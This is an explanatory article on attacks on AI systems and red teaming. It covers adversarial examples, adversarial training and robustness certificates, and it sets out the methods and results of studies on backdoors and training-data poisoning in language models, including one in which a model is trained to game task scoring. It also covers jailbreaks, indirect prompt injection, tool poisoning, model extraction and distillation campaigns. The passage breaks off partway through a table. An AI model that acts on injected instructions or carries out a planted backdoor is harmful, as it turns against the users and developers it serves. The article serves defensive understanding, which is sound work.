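# Attacks on AI systems and the role of red teaming in defence

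## What is an attack on an AI system, and what is red teaming?

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make the system act against the interests of its owner or user, or reveal what it should keep private. A stranger might hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read, or a competitor might copy a model by sending it many questions. Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does.

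The study of such attacks, called adversarial machine learning, is older than the language models behind today's chatbots. The first poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a system learns from, targeted a worm detector in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, and count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

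### How a model is trained and used

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or genuine. When the model is in use, a stage engineers also call deployment or inference, its parameters normally stay fixed and it produces an output for each new input.

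Training a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, takes several rounds. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of text, most of it from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read and check. Next, engineers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good answers. In a common final round, people compare alternative outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use these later rounds to make the model helpful and to make it refuse harmful requests.

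One company rarely does all of this. Data may come from thousands of websites, one firm may train the model, and another may build a product on it. An attacker who cannot reach the finished product may still reach one of its suppliers.

### What a language model receives, and how an agent acts

An email assistant that a software firm sells to offices might filter spam, summarise messages, draft replies and send them when the user asks. The language model inside it receives text from three sources. The firm's developers write standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might tell the model to be brief and never to share one customer's mail with another. The user types a request. The software then adds relevant outside material, such as emails, an attachment or a web page.

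All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database treats text from a web form as a command.

The assistant is also an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text, and the software around it runs the tools. Suppose the user writes, "Tell Anna I can meet on Thursday if I'm free." The software sends this to the model with a list of tools. The model's output names the calendar tool and gives a date. The software looks up the date, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model. The model's next output names the email tool and gives a message to Anna. The loop continues until the model produces a final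 answer for the user. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

An attack can do more harm when the AI system can use tools. An attacker who fools an agent can get it to send the user's files to somebody else, rather than just display a bad answer as a chatbot would. The harm depends largely on what the software allows the agent to do.

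### Threat models and the main classes of attack

Whether the email assistant is secure depends on who is attacking it, so any useful answer has to specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can control. One threat model might describe an outsider who can send the user a single message and wants to read the rest of the inbox. Another might describe a supplier's employee who can alter the training data. A defence that stops the outsider may do nothing to stop the employee, and testing the assistant against one gives little information about how secure it is against the other.

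Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks in much the same way. Their most basic division is between attacks that interfere with training, which take effect once the model is in use, and attacks on the finished model.

Attackers also differ in their access to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can only send queries and see the responses. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the model's design but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how well a system would withstand the strongest possible attacker, but such attacks are also realistic against models whose parameters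 anyone can download.

What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what they can control. Someone who has downloaded a public model can study every parameter without being able to change the copy that runs inside the email assistant. For generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, Vassilev and colleagues list four things an attacker might control: part of the training data, the queries, the outside resources that the model reads, and the model itself.

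That leaves the goal. An attacker may want:

- **a wrong output**, such as a false summary or a harmful message that the filter marks as safe;
- **a hijacked action**, in which an agent does something for the attacker with the user's permissions;
- **stolen information**, which may be private mail, training data or the model's own parameters;
- **loss of service**, where the system becomes too slow or too unreliable to use.

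NIST classes the first two as integrity violations, the third as a privacy compromise and the last as an availability breakdown. For generative AI, its taxonomy adds a further goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions to obtain something the system should refuse to give.

The email assistant offers a way in for every major class of attack.

| Attack | Where it enters the email assistant | Stage | Possible result |
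|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example: an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong | A sender alters an attachment that the spam filter will examine | Use | The filter lets a harmful message through |
| Data poisoning: planting material in training data to change what the trained model does | An outsider publishes text where the model's trainers are likely to collect it | Training | Summaries favour the outsider's products |
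| Backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | A supplier delivers a model that already contains the behaviour | Training, then use | The assistant works normally until an email contains the trigger |
| Model extraction: copying a model's parameters or abilities through many queries | A rival firm opens an account and sends the queries | Use | The rival obtains part of the model, or an imitation of it |
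| Jailbreak: a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules | The user types it as a request | Use | The assistant drafts a message that the developer's rules forbid |
| Indirect prompt injection: an attacker's instructions in outside material that the model reads | A stranger puts them in an email | Use | The assistant forwards private mail to the stranger |
| Tool poisoning: instructions for the model in a tool's description or other metadata | The maker of an add-on calendar puts them there | Use | The assistant passes the user's data to the add-on's maker |
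| Energy-latency attack: an input that consumes an unusual amount of computation | A customer submits it, or a sender mails it | Use | The assistant slows down or stops for everybody |

These classes overlap, and a single technique can serve several goals. The stranger's email in the sixth row could also make the assistant misreport a contract or stop it from searching the web, so the NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under integrity, privacy and availability. One attack can also prepare for another, since a rival who has extracted enough of a model can plan the next attack with nearly white-box knowledge.

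Two other bodies maintain reference lists that security teams use alongside NIST's. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups attackers' methods under 16 tactics, from gathering information about a target to damaging it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the ten most serious risks for language-model applications and publishes a companion list for agents. OWASP (2026) revised the ranking in August, and OWASP (2025) released the list for agents the previous December.

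### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easiest to tell apart by who is attacking whom, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules to get forbidden output, and the victims are the developer and anyone the output might later harm. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks through material that the model reads, and the victim is often the user, who may only have asked for a summary of their email.

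This difference affects what a defender can do. A firm can close the account of a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its assistant, but that would not work against instructions injected through an email, because the account belongs to the victim.

The two attacks can be worded very similarly, and an attacker may well put jailbreak text inside a web page or a document. In a middle case, a user types text that overrides the developer's system prompt, perhaps to make the assistant disclose it. Vassilev and colleagues call this direct prompt injection, and treat a jailbreak as one kind of attack that a system's main user can make.

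Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in a blog post that people kept using the term when they were talking about jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). According to *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison defines prompt injection as an attack that requires a developer's trusted prompt to be joined to untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters in the model itself. OWASP's definition of prompt injection is much wider. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Most jailbreaks would fit this definition, so one organisation's figure for "prompt injection" may include events that another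 would leave out.

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Criminals and governments can also use AI to attack ordinary computers, for example by having a model search a company's network for flaws. In that case the AI system is the attacker's tool, and it may be working exactly as its operator wishes. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, has separate focus areas for securing AI systems against attack, thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks, and using AI in defence.

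A single crime can involve both an attack on an AI system and an attack on something else. If a hacker jailbreaks a commercial chatbot to get help breaking into a computer network, only the jailbreak is an attack on an AI system. AI systems also run on ordinary servers, which intruders can enter with a stolen password. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to conventional cybersecurity and limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the way models learn from data.

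### Red teaming and the attack success rate

The term "red team" became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), security professionals adopted the term for staged attacks on buildings and computer networks, and AI developers then took it from them. In AI, red teaming means a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often using an attacker's methods, although specialists disagree about how much testing the term should cover.

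AI developers have a particular reason to test in this way. Vassilev and colleagues note that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic proof of security. Engineers mostly adopt a defence because it has appeared to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat it. A defence tested only against weak attacks has therefore not been tested well.

Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal under stated rules:

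*attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts*

If 20 of 1,000 malicious emails cause the assistant to forward private mail, the success rate is 2%. That number means little unless testers specify what counts as a success, what the attacker knew, and how many tries each attacker had. They should also report whether the attacks were static, meaning they came from a fixed list made before the defence was known, or adaptive, meaning someone designed or tuned them against that defence.

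An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can become likely to succeed over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker may learn from each failure and do better than the formula predicts, or may repeat a method that the system always blocks and do worse.

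A public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan showed both whether each model could be breached and how often attacks on it succeeded. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, helped to analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants to hijack agents through indirect prompt injection. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, but success rates differed sharply, so counting only which models were ever breached would make them all look equally weak. A buyer choosing between two assistants would want to see both figures.

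## How can a small change to an input fool a model?

Spammers made adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, before the term existed. They disguised the words that filters looked for or added words common in genuine mail. In 2013 and 2014, three papers formulated the search for such alterations as a mathematical problem that a computer could solve.

The earliest, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), first presented in 2013, examined programs that detect malicious PDF files and found them easy to evade. An email assistant might run such a check on every attachment. The detector gives each file a score and blocks those that score above zero, so the attacker wants a file that scores well below zero but still does its harm. Biggio and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks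 for the lowest-scoring file within a set distance of the original. The right measure of distance depends on the task. For instance, an attacker can add content to a working PDF but cannot easily remove it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and found them in image recognition. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. When they added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, the network still classified about half correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

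### The attacker's problem as a formula

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limited the attacker in a different way. Every input value may change, but none by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). The attacker's problem is then:

*maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i*

Here *x* is the original input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and *y* is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ, which has one small number δᵢ for each input value. The attacker cannot alter the model's parameters, θ. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the model's output is. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If software rescales those values to the range 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 lets the attacker move every value by one level.

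### Why many tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To push the score as high as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes then pushes the score up, and the total is:

*change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)*

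Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.5, and an attacker changes each input by ε = 0.01. Each change moves the score by only 0.005, but if they all push it the same way, together they move it by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, going from −2 to 3 raises the probability from 12% to 95%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.16. The attacker's effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and even a small photograph contains more than 100,000 values.

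### How gradients guide the search

A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker uses a gradient instead. The gradient has one number for each input value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same calculation, but computes the gradient for the parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

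Goodfellow and colleagues took one step, moving every input value by ε in whichever direction raised the loss. In their 2014 tests on handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A gradient is accurate only near the input where it was computed, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the input back whenever it goes past the limit.

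Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models around any given input. Later evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path from an original image to its altered version and found that it crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, whereas the theory assumes roughly one.

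*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples more to the data. Images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label, and ordinary training rewards a model for using them. To test this, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard model put it in a different category, then relabelled the image with that wrong category. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new model trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the categories. The researchers accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

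### Why an attack on one model often works on another

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which a company can keep secret. An attacker without them can train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. Biggio and colleagues had already described this approach, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested it on commercial services. After 800 queries to each, Amazon's system misclassified 96% of the altered inputs and Google's misclassified 89%.

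If two models learn the same faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest, a change that exploits those patterns will affect both. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives a simple example of two linear models that learn similar weights from different samples of handwritten 3s and 7s.

Transfer is far from certain, however. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one simple digit classifier on another, the second misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. A 2021 survey, *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that researchers did not yet understand the fundamental reasons for transfer. Hiding a model's parameters therefore makes attacks less reliable, but defenders cannot count on it to stop them.

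### Patterned glasses and altered road signs

In the experiments so far, the attacker could set every pixel exactly, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) reports that a digital attack on a face-recognition model changed pixels on the face by an average of 1.7 levels, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. The researchers therefore replaced invisible changes with a bold pattern confined to the frames of a pair of glasses.

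Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, and all three avoided recognition in at least 80% of their images, although one needed larger frames against one of the models. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Four of six attempts worked in at least 87% of images, and the other two in about 16%. The researchers knew everything about the models, stood at a fixed distance from the camera and worked in a room without outside windows. Ten years later, *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that anti-spoofing checks can detect flat accessories like these, and that the accessories work less well against commercial systems.

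Road signs are a harder target because the camera is moving. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign. Their model classified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But they had built the model themselves, had full access to it, and gave it images already cropped to the sign. A real car must first use a detector to find the sign in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool two common detectors. The following year, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the attack to detectors.

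The best evidence on commercial cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, two worked on all three runs, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

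Wang and colleagues found that the software around the model probably explains the gap. Once three of the four cars had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the sign had been gone for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Faking a sign should be easier, since a single false detection is enough. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, and measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it would have stopped. They show that an attack's high success rate against a model can be a poor guide to its effect on the whole vehicle, and that some cars on sale were vulnerable.

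### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to attack the model while training it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set this out as a min-max problem:

*minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε]*

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem from before, which is to find the worst permitted change to this example. The outer part is the defender's problem, which is to choose parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, the software runs a short gradient attack on a batch of examples, updates the parameters using the altered versions, and repeats this throughout training. Developers have since applied the idea to language models, with an automated attacker supplying the inputs.

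An early version of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 cut a network's error on their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. That attack is a weak test by today's standards, and many published defences have failed against attacks designed for them. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to measure *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled robust accuracy results in July 2026 from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

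| Test images | Limit on change (ε) | Most robust model, ordinary images | Same model, under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, changing each colour value by at most four levels out of 255 turns about one in five of the defended model's correct answers into wrong ones. A stronger attack could only lower the robust accuracy figures. Defended models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The last column overstates this loss because the best undefended models often have better designs or more training data. Compared with undefended models of the same design, the ImageNet models in the ranking were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

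The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested models of about the same strength in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026. The best of these models scored 79.7% on ordinary images and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

Reznik and colleagues also asked whether such models had learned to classify as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each of the four models used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but when two models always disagree over two options, their scores have to average 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people.

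Adversarial training protects against the changes the defender included in training. Training with a small ε does not include changes like the stickers on the stop sign, which altered a small area by a large amount.

### What a robustness certificate proves

A high robust accuracy means only that certain attacks failed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input within a stated distance, called the radius, can alter the model's answer. It holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it does not cover larger changes.

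Exact proofs of this kind are so demanding that most methods work only on models much smaller than those in practical use, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). Randomised smoothing scales better. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input cannot overturn the result. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the radius as:

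*r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))*

Here σ is the amount of noise, *p₁* is a cautious low estimate of how often the most common answer appears, and *p₂* is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p₁* = 99% and *p₂* = 1%, the radius is about 1.16.

This radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. A distance of 1.16 spread evenly over all these values allows each to change by less than one level out of 255. Changing every value by the four levels in the table above would give a distance of about 6, far more than the certificate covers.

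Models can certify fewer images at a larger radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for a 2020 method on CIFAR-10, where the radius is the sum of all the changes. The share of images that the model both classified correctly and could certify fell from 69.8% at a radius of 0.5 to 29.2% at a radius of 3.

Smoothing is also slow, since certifying one image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the model. Because it relies on random samples, it has a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an input that is not safe. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even that risk too high for security-critical uses, and builds networks with a strict limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, which gives certificates that don't depend on chance.

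### Why text is harder to attack with gradients

Words can't be adjusted slightly in the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with the model's parameters can compute a gradient for those numbers. But as *Elephant in the Room* (2020) points out, an altered embedding may not correspond to any real word. The attacker has to swap whole tokens instead, and can't try every combination, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ ways to fill just 20 positions.

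It is also unclear what should count as a small change to a text. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while replacing every word with a synonym may leave the meaning almost intact. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) noted both that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts and that discrete input has no usable gradient.

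These obstacles make gradient attacks on text harder but not impossible. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) cut one text model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. Gradients can still be calculated for everything in a language model after the choice of tokens, as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes, so they can at least suggest which swaps to try.

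*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compared image and text attacks on a model that accepts both kinds of input. The text attack was less effective despite using 12 times as much computation, though the researchers cautioned that better search methods might narrow the gap. Adding image input to a chatbot may therefore make it easier to attack.

Many attacks on language models do not need a small change. An altered stop sign has to look ordinary because drivers will see it, but a stranger writing to an email assistant can send any text, and there is no original to compare it with.

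## What can attackers do through training data and repeated queries?

Adversarial examples change only a model's input, but an attacker who can tamper with its training data can change its parameters. Someone with just a customer's account can learn part of a model's design, many of its abilities and some of its training text from its answers.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The firm behind the email assistant might pay another company to train its spam filter, or start from someone else's published model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how a dishonest supplier could exploit this. The researchers built image classifiers, starting with one for handwritten digits, that performed as well as the best honestly trained models on the customer's own test images but failed on inputs the attacker had chosen.

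An attacker can plant a backdoor through ordinary training by tampering with some of the data. Suppose some training images of digits have a small white patch in one corner and are all labelled 7, whatever digit they show. The model makes fewer errors in training if it learns to answer 7 whenever it sees the patch, which is called the trigger. It learns to read digits normally from the other images. A customer who tests the model on ordinary images will see nothing wrong, because none of them has the patch.

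An outsider can try to get poisoned material into data that developers collect from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined 10 popular datasets and described two ways to do this. Many datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored copies, so whoever later controls a page can change what a developer downloads. Others are snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, and an edit made just before the snapshot stays in the dataset even if a moderator soon removes it from the site. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

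They also proposed defences. A developer can check each downloaded file against a digital fingerprint that the dataset's maker recorded. The people who take snapshots can visit pages in a random order to make the timing hard to predict, or hold back new edits until moderators have time to check them.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models are harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 100,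 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A working backdoor would make the model write gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

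| Model's parameters | Training tokens (20 per parameter) | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens. An attacker who really needed 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to plant about 155,000 of them.

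The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the team resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

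Gibberish is convenient to test because it is harmless and measurable during pre-training, but most attackers would want something more useful. A more complex backdoor, such as one that makes an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation, might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not give their pre-trained models the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and earlier studies had not settled whether backdoors survive it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

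The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. However, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one common pre-training dataset, which is far more than 250 documents. The experiment is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model, but it does not show that anyone could plant a harmful backdoor in a finished commercial chatbot.

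### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data did little to weaken the poison in those experiments. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make an otherwise ineffective poison work. They told Qwen3-8B, a small public model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German.

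Next the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned. It was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, because it is a much larger feature of the text than one name. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers put this into a simple statistical model:

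*L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))*

*L* is how strongly the hidden behaviour appears, from 0 to 1, when a prompt contains the trigger but not the task. *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* ranges from 0 if the clean and poisoned tasks are unrelated to 1 if they match. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers use illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is then about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. It stays at 3% if the clean data is unrelated.

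The formula fits the general pattern but doesn't explain some results. For example, another small model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of simple tasks, each with a system prompt that told it to care only about the score. Another model then rated Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt, and judged 6.7% of them misaligned, compared with 4.3% before the training. The rate was 15.7% when clean examples of similar tasks made up 80% of the data, and 6.0% when the clean examples were school maths problems instead.

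These experiments used fine-tuning on small models and poison the researchers made themselves, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs in pre-training. Clean data does not always help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of human preference data in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

Their results expose a gap in one natural safety check. A developer might train a test model on a suspicious batch of data, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding the batch to the rest of the training data. Testing the batch as part of the full mixture would be safer. Developers could also remove features that mark where data came from, such as a supplier's template or tag, since these can act as triggers. In the German experiment, removing the names eliminated the effect in all nine settings the researchers tried, although they have not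 tested this as a defence.

A defender is unlikely to notice a backdoor from a model's everyday behaviour. Defenders have a better chance of catching it earlier, by checking records of where data came from, filtering the data, and searching the trained model for hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the model.

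### What queries reveal about a model's design

Model extraction needs no access to training, only an account and enough money for the queries. According to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), researchers have used queries to recover the procedure a language model uses to pick its next token, the prompts behind a product, and a model's entire last layer.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer. At that point the model has reduced the whole text to a list of internal numbers, *h*, and the last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

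*z = W × h*

Here *z* is the list of scores and *W* is a table of parameters that is the same for every prompt. If *h* has 2,048 numbers, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 columns of *W*, even though each list may contain tens of thousands of scores. An attacker who collects enough of these lists can calculate how many independent patterns they contain, which gives the length of *h*. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover *W*, apart from differences that have no effect on the output.

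For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This confirmed that the models' hidden dimensions, the lengths of the internal lists of numbers fed into that layer, were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. The last layer is only a small part of a model and is not enough to run a working copy. The method relies on the numerical scores a model returns, so providers can make the attack harder by returning less detailed scores. They might also notice an account that requests scores in bulk and has little use for the text.

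### Copying a model's abilities

A rival may be able to copy a model without its parameters. In distillation, engineers collect a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions and train a "student" model to imitate them. AI companies routinely use this method on their own products to make smaller, cheaper models.

In 2026, American companies accused Chinese ones of doing this to their models without permission. In February, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's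 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By April, Google and xAI had made similar accusations, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to Congress.

The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five:

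| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
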